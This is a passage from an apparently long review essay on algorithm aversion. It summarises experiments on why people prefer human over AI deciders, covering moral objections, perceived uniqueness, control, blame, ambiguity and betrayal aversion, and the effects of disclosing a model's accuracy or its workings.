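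### Moral decisions and machines without minds

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, propose a different reason for the objection, namely that people think moral decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. In one of their nine studies, 240 people read that either a committee or a supercomputer decided which prisoners to release on parole. On a five-point scale, they rated the committee's role as much more acceptable than the computer's (3.42 against 1.80). They also thought the computer was less able to think and plan (2.73 against 3.88 for the committee) and almost unable to feel (1.20 against 3.70).

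These differences in perceived mind statistically accounted for about 60% of the gap in acceptability. But people who dislike the idea of a computer granting parole may also be less willing to credit it with a mind. Bigman and Gray tried to make people see more feeling in a medical computer by giving it an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions, but acceptability hardly changed (2.43, against 2.29 for a flat voice). This is weak evidence against their explanation, since people rated even the expressive computer only 1.95 out of 5 for feeling.

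In the parole study, people could assume that the computer would decide badly, so participants in another study were told how the decision turned out. They read about a child who faced permanent paralysis and an operation that could cure him but had a 5% chance of killing him. Even after reading that the operation had succeeded, people found it less acceptable for a computer to have made the decision than for a doctor (2.71 against 3.43). But one success is little evidence of how often a computer is right, so participants may still have been unsure of the odds.

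A further study removed most of that uncertainty by giving the success rates of a doctor and a computer. It asked 201 people which of the two should decide about the operation. Only 7% chose the computer when both were right 75% of the time, but 72% chose it when it was right 95% of the time and the doctor 75%.

If people had rejected the computer only because they didn't know its odds, giving both deciders the same odds should have left them indifferent. The 93% who chose the doctor must have had some other reason, though it could have been weak, since even a slight preference is enough to choose between equal options. When the computer failed a fifth as often as the doctor, most people chose the computer, but more than a quarter still chose the doctor.

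A newer study suggests that people may also object to how they expect a machine to reason. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett ran four experiments with 2,604 people. Participants expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, meaning more willing to judge an action by its total consequences, even if it harms someone. They also distrusted advisers who reasoned this way. People with this objection think they know roughly how the machine would decide, and they dislike that way of deciding.

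### The belief that one's own case is unusual

Patients may accept that an AI works well for most people and still worry that it will treat them as an average case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, call this worry *uniqueness neglect*. In three of their experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery, participants compared a human provider with either another human or an AI, and saw how well each had performed. They rated their preference from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider.

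When the AI and the human performed equally well, people preferred the human. Average ratings across the three services ranged from 4.64 to 5.25 when the AI was slightly better, and from 5.48 to 5.97 when it was much better. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) therefore objected to the claim that people had resisted AI even when it was superior, arguing that people had chosen the better provider, as they should.

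Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. People had favoured a superior AI less strongly than an equally superior human, so being an AI counted against a provider, but accuracy could outweigh it. In another experiment, people chose between human and AI providers that differed in accuracy (81% to 87%) and price ($20 to $60). Whether the provider was human affected their choices slightly more than accuracy did and much more than price did. Accuracy would probably have mattered more if it had varied more widely.

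The best evidence that people resist medical AI because they see themselves as unique comes from Longoni and colleagues. They found that the resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

People still seem to prefer humans for health advice. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports a study in which people found advice from nurses more credible than advice from AI, although the nature of the advice often mattered more than its source.

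### Keeping the final say

People might also reject an AI's decision because they want to decide for themselves. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) measured how much this matters in three experiments with about 210 people each. Participants compared an algorithm with a human expert, either for investing money or for finding a date. Each adviser either gave the user the final say or acted automatically, and offered either a better or a worse result (a 21% or 3% return on the investment, or a 95% or 75% accurate match). Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

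The table shows how far their preference shifted towards the algorithm when it offered the better result or gave them the final say.

| Decision | Shift when the algorithm's result was better | Shift when it gave users the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary investment | 2.40 | 0.50 |
| Investment of a real £1 | 2.04 | Not significant |
| Imaginary date | 1.30 | 1.70 |

Control mattered little for investments but a lot for dating. This makes sense, since people can judge for themselves whether they want to meet someone but may not know which shares to buy. People might care more about control if more than £1 were at stake.

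But people wanted control over the human expert too. In the dating experiment, taking the final say away from users reduced the appeal of the human and the algorithm by about the same amount. A wish for control therefore explains why people hesitate to hand over a decision, but not why they would hand it to a human and refuse a machine. It could still produce algorithm aversion in practice if AI systems usually give people less say than human advisers do.

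When participants were told about control and results for both the human and the algorithm, they had no significant preference between the two for investments and only a slight preference for the human in dating. That slight preference is hard to attribute to ambiguity about accuracy, because participants saw the same kind of accuracy figure for both.

Many people seem happy for a machine to contribute as long as a human decides. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer.

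### Having someone to blame

Concern about blame could make people more or less willing to let machines decide. A manager might hand an unpleasant decision to an algorithm to avoid being blamed for it, while an employee who loses their job might want a human to hold responsible.

Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested the manager's motive with 288 people in Germany. Participants imagined being an executive who had to predict how well ten employees would perform. Some read that the best would be promoted, and others that the worst would be dismissed. They could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm about as accurate as they were.

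Only 23% of participants used the algorithm. If people wanted to shift blame, they should have used it more for dismissals than for promotions, but the difference was small and not significant (25% versus 21%). Seeing the algorithm make practice predictions had a larger effect, halving its use from 30% to 15%. But no jobs were at stake and nobody would hold the participants responsible, so a real manager might behave differently.

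The experiments on fairness rules offer a little evidence about the employee's motive. When changing the rule cost the decider €10, few workers paid to have a human decider they could blame. But it's hard to blame somebody for applying a rule when changing it would have cost them their pay. People might also be warier of human deciders than of machines, because humans can betray their trust.

The wish for someone to blame may weaken as machines seem more independent. In *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues argue that people will hold a robot responsible to the extent that they think it understands the situation, acts intentionally and has free will. If they are right, people find machines hard to blame for the same reason they reject them as moral deciders, which is that machines seem to lack a mind.

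### Overriding a better algorithm to look skilled

Employees may also worry about what their use of an algorithm reveals about them. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this worry can lead them to override an algorithm that they know is better than they are.

A worker forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will happen. He forms his own view, sees an algorithm's prediction, and then makes his forecast. His manager sees both the prediction and the forecast, and later learns the outcome. The worker is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and only he knows which. A skilled worker is more accurate than the algorithm, and an unskilled one less accurate. The worker wants the manager to think he is skilled.

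Decisions would be most accurate if skilled workers used their own judgement and unskilled workers followed the algorithm. But this arrangement can't last, because if only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, overriding it would prove that a worker was skilled, so unskilled workers would start doing it too.

Suppose skilled workers are right 90% of the time, the algorithm 75% and unskilled workers 60%, and that their errors are unrelated. When an unskilled worker disagrees with the algorithm, the algorithm is right two times in three. Solving the model with these numbers, he nevertheless overrides it in about two thirds of such cases. The manager's beliefs then look like this:

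| What the manager sees | Chance that the worker is skilled |
|---|---|
| He overrode the algorithm and was right | 69% |
| He agreed with the algorithm and was right | 55% |
| He overrode the algorithm and was wrong | 27% |
| He agreed with the algorithm and was wrong | 14% |

An unskilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm has a one in three chance of being right. If he overrides it, the manager will put the chance that he is skilled at 69% if he turns out to be right and 27% if he turns out to be wrong, which averages about 41% (⅓ × 69% + ⅔ × 27%). If he follows it, the figures are 55% and 14%, and the average is also about 41% (⅔ × 55% + ⅓ × 14%). The averages match because overriding looks less impressive the more often unskilled workers do it, so they override until neither choice makes them look better. As a result, they are right about 65% of the time, when they could have been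 right 75% of the time by always following the algorithm.

The worker in this model knows all the relevant accuracy rates and doesn't dislike machines or unknown odds. Weitzner also shows that workers override the algorithm more when it is less accurate, partly because they lose less accuracy by doing so and partly because skilled workers disagree with it more often, so overriding makes a worker look more skilled. An observer could easily mistake this for greater wariness of an uncertain machine.

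Weitzner cites some evidence that fits the model. In one study, patients rated doctors lower when they used computerised recommendations. In another, 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, though they may simply have made mistakes. The model can't explain why anonymous participants in online experiments reject algorithms, because no manager is watching them. It could be tested in a workplace by hiding the algorithm's predictions from managers. Workers would then be judged only on whether they were right, so unskilled ones should follow the algorithm.

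### Which of these results doubt about one's own case can explain

A defender of the ambiguity explanation has a good reply to the evidence on uniqueness, which is that a patient who says an AI might miss what is special about her is doubting its accuracy in her own case. Suppose she knows that a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time overall, but thinks that for someone like her the doctor's accuracy is between 75% and 85% and the AI's is between 65% and 95%. If she gives the worst case a weight of α = 0.8 and the best case the rest, the doctor is worth 0.77 to her and the AI 0.71. She chooses the doctor even though her best guess for both is 80%, and repeating the overall figure won't change her mind.

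This fits the findings of Longoni and colleagues well. Personalised care should narrow the range of accuracy a patient thinks the AI might have, and if she doesn't consider other people unusual, she has no reason to widen that range for them. But simple pessimism about the AI's accuracy for people like her would produce the same results, and the experiments can't distinguish the two explanations because the researchers didn't ask participants for a best guess and a range for the AI's accuracy in their own cases.

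Five studies in the American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* also suggest that doubts about accuracy matter in medicine. People's preference for following a human over an AI was stronger when they were told they didn't need care than when they were told they might need it urgently. A general objection to machines making diagnoses should apply equally to both kinds of news. Doubts about accuracy should matter more after good news, because wrongly believing an all-clear can be fatal, while a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary visit to the doctor. Again, these doubts could come from pessimism about the AI's accuracy or from not knowing its odds of being right.

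The reply works less well for the child's operation, where 93% chose the doctor over the computer at equal success rates. An objection to machines making life-and-death decisions seems more likely here than a worry that the computer would miss something special about this child. He was a stranger to the participants, and Longoni and colleagues found that resistance disappeared when people were choosing for somebody else.

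Ambiguity aversion can explain part of the wish for control, since someone who can veto a decision is protected from the worst case. It can't explain why people wanted as much control over a human as over a machine, unless the human's odds seemed just as vague. In that case, ambiguity gives them no reason to prefer the human. It also doesn't explain why the worker in Weitzner's model overrides the machine, since that worker knows all the odds.

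The reply fails most clearly for the workers who paid for a human decider. They may well have worried that a fixed rule would be unfair in their own case, but paying for the human made their odds harder to know. In a follow-up experiment, researchers could tell workers the rule and their earnings before they chose. Workers would then know exactly what the computer would pay them, which would give anyone averse to ambiguity even more reason to choose it. Those who still paid for the human would have to expect a better share or value the human's freedom to make an exception.

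## Whether people's attitudes to ambiguity differ between humans and machines

Ambiguity aversion can make a patient distrust an AI more than her doctor only if the AI's odds seem vaguer to her, or if she dislikes vague odds more when they come from a machine. Most experiments on distrust of AI measure neither. *Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* reports a laboratory experiment relevant to both, in which participants had money at stake.

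### The same attitudes towards both analysts

The experiment was about financial forecasts from a human analyst and a machine-learning one. The researchers measured how participants felt about not knowing the odds that a forecast would be accurate. Separately, they measured how accurate participants expected each analyst to be.

Participants had similar attitudes to ambiguity whether the analyst making the forecast was human or machine, and on average they were ambiguity-seeking. Vague odds therefore made both analysts more attractive to them, the opposite of what the ambiguity explanation requires. Henkel's students, who bet on the weather, were also slightly ambiguity-seeking.

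Participants were also about equally insensitive towards the two analysts, meaning they reacted too little to differences in how likely a forecast was to be accurate. If insensitivity reflects how much ambiguity people see, as in the version of alpha-maxmin that Henkel sets out, then the machine's odds didn't look much vaguer to them than the human's.

Participants did distinguish between the analysts in their beliefs. They expected the machine to be more accurate, and this optimism predicted greater trust in it.

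A little algebra shows why equal attitudes are a problem for the ambiguity explanation. A person with insensitivity a and aversion b values an ambiguous source with a best-guess accuracy of p at (1 − a) × p + (a − b)/2. If a and b are the same for both analysts, the second part cancels out when we compare them:

value of the AI − value of the human = (1 − a) × (best guess for the AI − best guess for the human)

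The aversion term b no longer appears, so as long as a is below 1, the person prefers whichever analyst they think is more accurate, however much they dislike unknown odds.

I wouldn't treat this as settling the matter for all kinds of AI, though.

A laboratory experiment can miss a small difference in attitudes, and the average preference for humans over AI is itself small. Financial forecasting is also poorly suited to studying the causes of distrust, because these participants favoured the machine. Taking the same measurements for parole or medical diagnosis, where people usually prefer a human, would be a harder test.

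Even within finance, beliefs about AI vary. Investors in Stradi and Verdickt's experiments found an AI's forecast slightly less credible than a bank's, but those who knew more about AI responded more to its forecasts. If attitudes to ambiguity are much the same for humans and machines, such differences in belief could explain why one group tends to prefer the machine and another the human.

### Blunting trust without lowering it

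In the analyst experiment, ambiguity affected trust through insensitivity rather than wariness. More insensitive participants were less likely to act on their own beliefs about accuracy. The researchers call insensitivity a "cognitive barrier" between beliefs and trust.

Suppose two investors both think that a human analyst is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%. One has an insensitivity of 0.2 and the other 0.6. The formula makes the AI's 10-point advantage worth 8 points to the first investor and 4 to the second. Suppose also that both are slightly more comfortable with a human, by the equivalent of 5 points. The first investor still picks the AI, but the second picks the human because they give the AI's advantage so little weight that a mild preference for people outweighs it. This can happen even if the second investor doesn't dislike unknown odds or have a low opinion of the AI.

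Insensitivity can also make people too ready to use a bad system, as well as too slow to use a good one. If both investors thought the AI was right only 60% of the time, its disadvantage would be worth 8 points to the first and 4 to the second, and a mild enthusiasm for new technology could lead the second to follow the AI anyway. Irlenbusch's survey found both mistakes, and ambiguity aversion by itself would explain only why people are too slow to use a good system.

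The evidence for this is a correlation, since nobody can assign people to be insensitive. Careless participants could also produce it, because someone who answers at random will look insensitive and seem to ignore their own beliefs. But insensitivity was higher among participants who knew more about finance, and they don't seem the most likely to answer carelessly.

An experiment on trust between people supports the same idea by varying the ambiguity itself. In *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, Evans and Krueger (2017) gave participants information about how likely another person was to repay their trust. This information affected their decisions more when the probabilities were precise than when they were ambiguous.

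The result for financial literacy seems odd at first, because Henkel found that people became more insensitive when they had less information. The researchers suggest that financially literate people see more ambiguity in whether a forecast will be accurate. That seems plausible, since people who have studied markets know how often confident forecasts fail. It might also help explain why the national security professionals tested by Logg and colleagues discounted all advice. If experts see more ambiguity in every forecast, they will respond less to every adviser, and a researcher who tested only the algorithm could mistake this for algorithm aversion.

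### Depending on people when the odds are the same

Farjam (2019), in *On whom would I want to depend; humans or computers?*, found that participants preferred outcomes that depended on states generated by a computer to outcomes that depended on other people's decisions, even when both gave the same distribution of outcomes. If people disliked machines because machines resemble Ellsberg's unknown urn, we would expect the opposite preference.

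Those other people had made their decisions in a morally neutral setting, without knowing that anyone else's outcome would depend on them, so they couldn't have been trying to help, exploit or outwit the participants. Farjam's earlier working paper, *On whom would I want to depend; Humans or nature?* (2015), reports a similar preference for states of nature over human decisions, even though participants knew that the distributions were identical. Ambiguity aversion can't explain that preference when the odds are known. Perhaps people don't quite believe stated odds when a human is involved, or they dislike depending on others.

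The computer in Farjam's experiment only generated outcomes, and people who accept that might still object to a computer choosing their medical treatment. But the ambiguity explanation is about how people feel towards uncertain outcomes, and Farjam's participants favoured those generated by the computer.

Economists often have people play a game against a programmed opponent and then against a human, and attribute any difference in behaviour to uncertainty about the human's strategy. Farjam argues that if people prefer to depend on computers regardless of strategy, that preference explains some of the difference. The same caution applies to experiments that use a machine to study betrayal.

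### Being let down by a person or by a machine

*Betrayal aversion* is a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, beyond any dislike of losing money. Economists usually study it by comparing a bet on another person's honesty with a similar bet on chance. In *A Jagged Little Pill*, a dissertation on how people respond to AI and data, Kormylo (2023) recounts that people tend to demand better odds before they bet on the person. But Evans and Krueger found people more willing to trust somebody than to take a risk that involved nobody else.

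Products can make people feel betrayed too. In one study that Kormylo describes, participants chose between two airbags. With the first, a driver had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. The second cut this to 1% but added a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. Only about a third chose the second, although it was almost twice as safe.

Betrayal aversion is easy to confuse with ambiguity aversion because both can stop someone from trusting a stranger. In a typical *trust game*, one player can give money to another, which increases the total, and the second player then decides whether to share it. The first player may keep her money because she doesn't know the odds of getting anything back, or because being cheated would hurt more than losing the same amount to bad luck.

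In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) sometimes replaced the second player with a machine that made each choice as often as humans do. This kept the odds the same but removed the person who could betray the participant. The researchers confirmed that the switch changed neither participants' attitudes to ambiguity nor their beliefs about how others would behave.

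Betrayal aversion and attitudes to ambiguity both influenced how much people trusted. But participants trusted the machine more than the human even after the researchers controlled for beliefs and attitudes to ambiguity. So attitudes to ambiguity helped explain why some people trusted less than others, but not why people trusted humans less than machines. Any explanation of algorithm aversion needs to account for a difference in trust between humans and machines, and in this study that difference favoured the machine.

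Software that estimates emotions from facial expressions also detected more anger when participants were deciding whether to trust a human. This fits with betrayal aversion, though some of the extra trust in the machine could come from the plain preference for computers that Farjam found. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer's *Trust in Humans and Robots* seems to have found less difference in behaviour, since its full title describes the two kinds of trust as economically similar but emotionally different.

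### A financial adviser with a conflict of interest

The machine in the trust game only imitated people. Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025), in *Till Tech Do Us Part*, studied betrayal with an adviser whose advice was worth taking. An earlier version, in Kormylo's dissertation, describes two experiments in detail.

In the first, 275 people recruited online played 40 rounds of an investment game for real money. In each round they could choose how much to invest in a risky asset or let an adviser decide. Some had a human adviser, an MBA student whom they met on a video call, and others had an algorithm. Both gave the same advice, because the student submitted the algorithm's recommendations. Participants learned that people who used the adviser earned more on average.

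After ten rounds, some participants read one of two warnings. One said that the adviser would occasionally make an accidental error. The other said that it would occasionally over-invest even when it wasn't clear that the market was good, and explained that the adviser's incentives differed from the participant's. The table shows how often participants used the adviser in the remaining 30 rounds.

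| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Occasional accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Occasional self-interested decisions | 29.1% | 46.2% |

Only a human who might act selfishly put people off. Participants who read this warning about the human also reported more concern about being betrayed, while those who read the same warning about the algorithm didn't. Avoiding the human reduced people's earnings by about a fifth, although that estimate is uncertain (p = 0.072).

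The second experiment, with 123 students and a different human adviser, gave a similar result. The warning about selfishness reduced use of the human by about 12 percentage points and didn't significantly change use of the algorithm. The drop in use of the human was only marginally significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two advisers was clearer (p = 0.026).

The warning about errors is more relevant to the ambiguity explanation because participants learned that the adviser could go wrong "occasionally", without learning how often. If people were especially averse to unknown odds from a machine, this warning should have reduced their use of the algorithm. Use was, if anything, slightly higher, but participants had also heard that the adviser did better on average, which may have reassured them that errors were rare.

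It's less clear how far the finding about betrayal extends. Participants had met the human adviser but saw only an animation of the algorithm, so they started with more of a relationship with the human. Kormylo suggests that people may still fear betrayal by an algorithm when their physical safety is at stake, as they did with the airbags. A chatbot that talks like a friend might also make people fear betrayal more than a trading formula does.

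This is in some tension with Erlei and colleagues, who suggested that people avoided an AI shopping assistant because a leak of their data would feel like a betrayal. Both could be right if people feel betrayed by the company that handles their data rather than by the software. But if algorithms seldom make people feel betrayed, betrayal aversion should usually push people towards AI, and the distrust that remains must have another cause.

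### Lying to a human or a machine auditor

So far, people have responded to ambiguity in much the same way whether they face a human or a machine. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, found an apparent exception when the rules were hidden, but people took more risk with the machine than with the human.

In their experiment, 170 students each privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One randomly chosen student per session won €15 times the number they had reported, if they passed an audit. Because 95 of the 100 cards were 2s, almost everyone drew a 2, so the researchers could tell who had lied.

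The auditor was either a human or an algorithm, and both followed the same rules. The larger the reported number, the more likely the auditor was to check the card, and the larger the lie, the more likely a checked student was to be punished. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a simple formula:

chance of punishment = (number reported − number drawn) / 10

A student who drew a 2 got €30 for reporting it honestly and €15 if punished for lying. Reporting a 3 paid €42 on average, compared with €51 for a 4, €57 for a 5 and €60 for a 6. Students who cared only about their average winnings should always have reported a 6, but a cautious student might prefer a smaller lie.

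Half of the groups knew these rules. The others knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the payout.

| Auditor and rules | Honest | Lied partly | Reported a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, rules disclosed | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, rules disclosed | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Human, rules hidden | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, rules hidden | 42% | 11% | 47% |

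When students knew the rules, they treated the two auditors alike. Among those who lied, the size of the lie barely differed (d = −0.12; negative values mean bigger lies to the machine). When the rules were hidden, the difference was much larger (d = −0.75), and nearly half of the students facing the machine told the biggest lie they could.

Ambiguity aversion instead predicts that people would be more honest the vaguer the auditor seemed. Someone who judged each option by its worst case would assume that any lie would be punished, leaving them with €15, and would take the €30 for being honest. If the hidden machine seemed vaguer than the hidden human, students should have lied to it less.

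Insensitivity fits the pattern better. Suppose a student who doesn't know the rules treats every lie as having a 50% chance of punishment. Reporting a 3 then pays €30 on average, no more than honesty, while reporting a 6 pays €52.50. A small lie is no longer worthwhile, so students should either be honest or report a 6. Protte and Mir Djawadi make a similar argument about all-or-nothing strategies. Small lies did become rarer with both auditors when the rules were hidden, and they almost disappeared with the machine.

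This would explain the difference between the auditors only if students were more insensitive towards the machine, and the analysts experiment found no such difference. Protte and Mir Djawadi didn't measure attitudes to ambiguity or ask students how likely they thought punishment was. They suggest instead that lying to a person feels wrong, while lying to a machine with unknown rules feels more like gambling. The difference seems less likely to come from a belief that the machine was inaccurate, because most students thought humans were more prone to error.

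Each group had only 38 to 48 students, and the share who lied at all didn't differ significantly between groups (p = 0.435). The two effect sizes come from the 82 students who lied. Among them, hiding the rules widened the gap between the auditors by about half a point on the card scale. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a standard error almost as large, so chance could easily have produced that change. The share of all students who reported a 6 is better evidence. Hiding the rules widened the gap in that share by 29 percentage points, more than twice the standard error.

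The experiment also can't separate an unknown process from unknown odds, since students who didn't know the rules didn't know the odds either. And the students were betting against the auditor, whereas a patient who follows an AI's advice is betting on it. Still, if people generally disliked opaque machines, the students should have been reluctant to stake money on what the hidden machine would do, but they were more willing to do so than when the auditor was a hidden human.

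### Stating an AI's accuracy as a number or a range

None of these experiments varied how precisely people knew an AI's accuracy while keeping its average accuracy the same. Nguyen (2026), in *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, has registered a trial that would do this. The trial is due to recruit 300 people and end on 31 December 2026. The registry entry, dated 31 August 2026, contains no results.

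Participants will estimate the calories in three photographed meals, see an AI's estimate for each, and then revise their own, earning money for accuracy. Before they start, 125 will read that the AI was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases. Another 125 will read that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of them, and that no more precise figure is available. The remaining 50 will read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone will see the same AI estimates, and Nguyen will compare how much weight each group gives them.

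Participants will also make paid choices between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds, which measure their attitude to ambiguity. Under alpha-maxmin, someone who gives the worst and best cases equal weight (α = 0.5) should value the number and the range equally. People who give the worst case more weight (a higher α) should rely on the AI less when they see the range instead of the number, and people with a lower α should rely on it more.

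Nguyen's calibration implies that the range would lower the weight on advice by roughly 0.15 for the most ambiguity-averse participants and raise it by about as much for the most ambiguity-seeking. The gap between the algorithm and human labels in the experiments by Logg and colleagues was about the same size. If Nguyen finds this pattern, it would be good evidence that unknown accuracy affects how much people rely on AI through their attitude to ambiguity. It wouldn't show that ambiguity explains why people prefer humans, because the trial has no human adviser. The average effect could be zero or positive if these participants turn out to be ambiguity-seeking, like those in the analysts experiment.

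The range might instead lower reliance among everyone, including people who like ambiguity. That would suggest that people are pessimistic and take "65 to 95" as a sign that the AI's accuracy is probably below 80. Nguyen can check this because participants will give their best guess of the accuracy, along with the lowest and highest values they think plausible. They will also rate how clear the statement was, so Nguyen can tell whether the range merely confused them.

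People who read "80 of 100" might also rely on the AI more than people who read nothing, either because they dislike unknown odds or because the figure is higher than they expected. If the people who read nothing already have a best guess of about 80, higher expectations can't explain the difference.

We could conclude little from a null result, as Nguyen states in advance. If the effect is as large as the calibration implies, the trial has an 85% chance of detecting it. But a few choices between urns measure a person's attitude to ambiguity imprecisely, which makes its link with reliance look weaker than it is. If this shrinks the measured effect by about a quarter, the chance of detecting it falls to 62%.

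## Whether telling people the accuracy or the process removes the distrust

If people reject an AI because of something they don't know about it, telling them should make them use it more. Learning its accuracy should help if they dislike unknown odds, and learning its process should help if they want to know how it decides. Neither should make a difference if they object to machines making decisions.

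### Choosing a 60% human over a 70% algorithm

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in Germany in which 143 students knew the exact odds of success for both an algorithm and human experts. Each student played a businessperson offering a service to customers and chose which of the two would carry it out. The algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the human experts 60%. Students received €2 for turning up and another €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the humans cost them 40 cents on average.

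Each student saw one of six services and, before choosing, rated from 0 to 10 how serious the consequences of failure could be. The odds and payments were the same for every service.

| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 48% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 55% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.87 | 39% |
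| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 24% |

Overall, 39% chose the humans. The share was 49% for the three most serious services and 29% for the other three. Filiz and colleagues had expected fewer people to choose the humans for the serious services, reasoning that people would think harder when more was at stake and so notice that the algorithm's 70% was better than the humans' 60%.

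Ambiguity aversion can't explain these choices, because the students knew both odds. Risk aversion can't explain them either, because the algorithm offered a better chance of winning the same prize. The students who chose the humans must have either wanted something besides the €4 or misunderstood the task, although they had to pass a test on the instructions first. An objection to machines making grave decisions would fit the pattern well.

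No real scan or prisoner depended on the choice, though, and 40 cents is a small price for expressing a view about who should judge criminal cases. A patient who faced a higher risk of a wrong diagnosis might be less willing to insist on a human doctor.

The services also differ in how common automation already is. Computers already forecast the weather, while few people have ridden in a driverless car. When Filiz and colleagues grouped the services this way, they found a gap of 16 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance but was close to the 20-point gap for seriousness. With only 22 to 25 students per service, the experiment can't separate the effect of seriousness from the effect of how common automation is.

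A bigger limitation is that every student knew the success rates. The experiment shows that some distrust remains when people know the precise odds, but not how much distrust knowing them removes. If 60% of the students would have chosen the humans without the rates, knowing them removed about a third of the distrust, but if only 40% would have, it removed almost none. Nguyen's trial should help measure that effect because it includes a group that reads nothing about the AI's accuracy.

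### Whether people believe the figure

A defender of the ambiguity explanation could reply that people don't believe the stated rate. The students in Germany had little reason to doubt it, because a card drawn from a pack decided whether the service succeeded, and they could see the cards. The algorithm's pack had seven winning cards and three blanks, and the humans' pack had six and four. The students could therefore work out their chance of winning €4, whatever they thought of driverless cars.

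The doubt would also have to be larger than a student is likely to have about ten cards on a table. Suppose she gives the worst case a weight of α = 0.8, accepts 60% for the humans and has a best guess of 70% for the algorithm. She prefers the humans only if the range she considers possible for the algorithm's true rate is wider than about 53% to 87%.

But the experiment is a little strange because the students were choosing between two packs of cards, with no algorithm involved. Some may have answered the question in the story, about who should read MRI scans, instead of the one about money. In the story, they could well doubt that a computer succeeds 70% of the time. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that the stated rates may not have matched what students expected of each technology.

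Outside the laboratory, people may only partly accept what they learn about an AI's accuracy. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who thought an AI was more accurate were more likely to hand decisions to it. When they revised their beliefs about its accuracy, they moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose people respond to a published accuracy figure the same way, and a patient who expects an AI to be right 60% of the time sees a figure that should raise her estimate to 80%. She will raise it only to about 70% and still choose a doctor she believes is right 75% of the time, so disclosure will fail even though her distrust is entirely about accuracy.

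A patient can also believe the overall accuracy figure but doubt that it applies to her. The card experiment excluded this doubt because every draw from a pack had the same chance of winning. So distrust can persist even when people have no reason to think their own case is different, but in a hospital such doubts could increase it considerably.

### Adjusting a forecast by two points

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also told people how accurate a model was. In the first study, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real school students to forecast how the students had ranked on a maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and that it might do better or worse on the students they were about to see.

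Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20.

These participants had a figure for the model's accuracy but not for their own. If they disliked unknown odds, they should have leaned towards the model, yet two thirds of those who couldn't change its forecasts preferred to rely on themselves. They may have thought an error of 17.5 percentiles was large and that they could do better.

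The second study, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the forecasts:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

A veto can protect an ambiguity-averse person from the worst case, but an adjustment of 2 percentiles gives little protection against a model that misses by 17.5 percentiles on average. If people had wanted protection from the model's worst errors, more of them should have chosen it when they could correct it more. They seem to have wanted some say in the forecast, however small.

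The wish to modify forecasts isn't specific to those made by machines. In a supplementary study, people also preferred to use a previous participant's forecasts when they could modify them. The dating experiment by Schaap and colleagues suggested the same.

Letting people modify a model's forecasts can also change what they believe about the model. In the third study, people who had been free to modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better at forecasting than they were. So when people who use an algorithm think it's accurate, that belief may partly result from their using it.

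### Showing the workings to people who know the accuracy

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated this design and added information about the process. Their 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, from facts such as the temperature and the time of day, and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. Everyone learned that the model's forecasts were off by 80 bikes on average, when average demand was 190. About half also saw six charts, each showing how one factor raises or lowers the forecast. The model adds these effects together, so the charts showed its whole logic.

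This comes close to the experiment needed to separate the effect of an unknown process from that of unknown accuracy. Participants also differed in how far they could change the model's forecasts. One group could change them freely, so only the other 180 people had to decide whether to use the model at all.

Among those 180, 64% of the people who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. The difference was not significant. Letting people adjust a forecast by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%.

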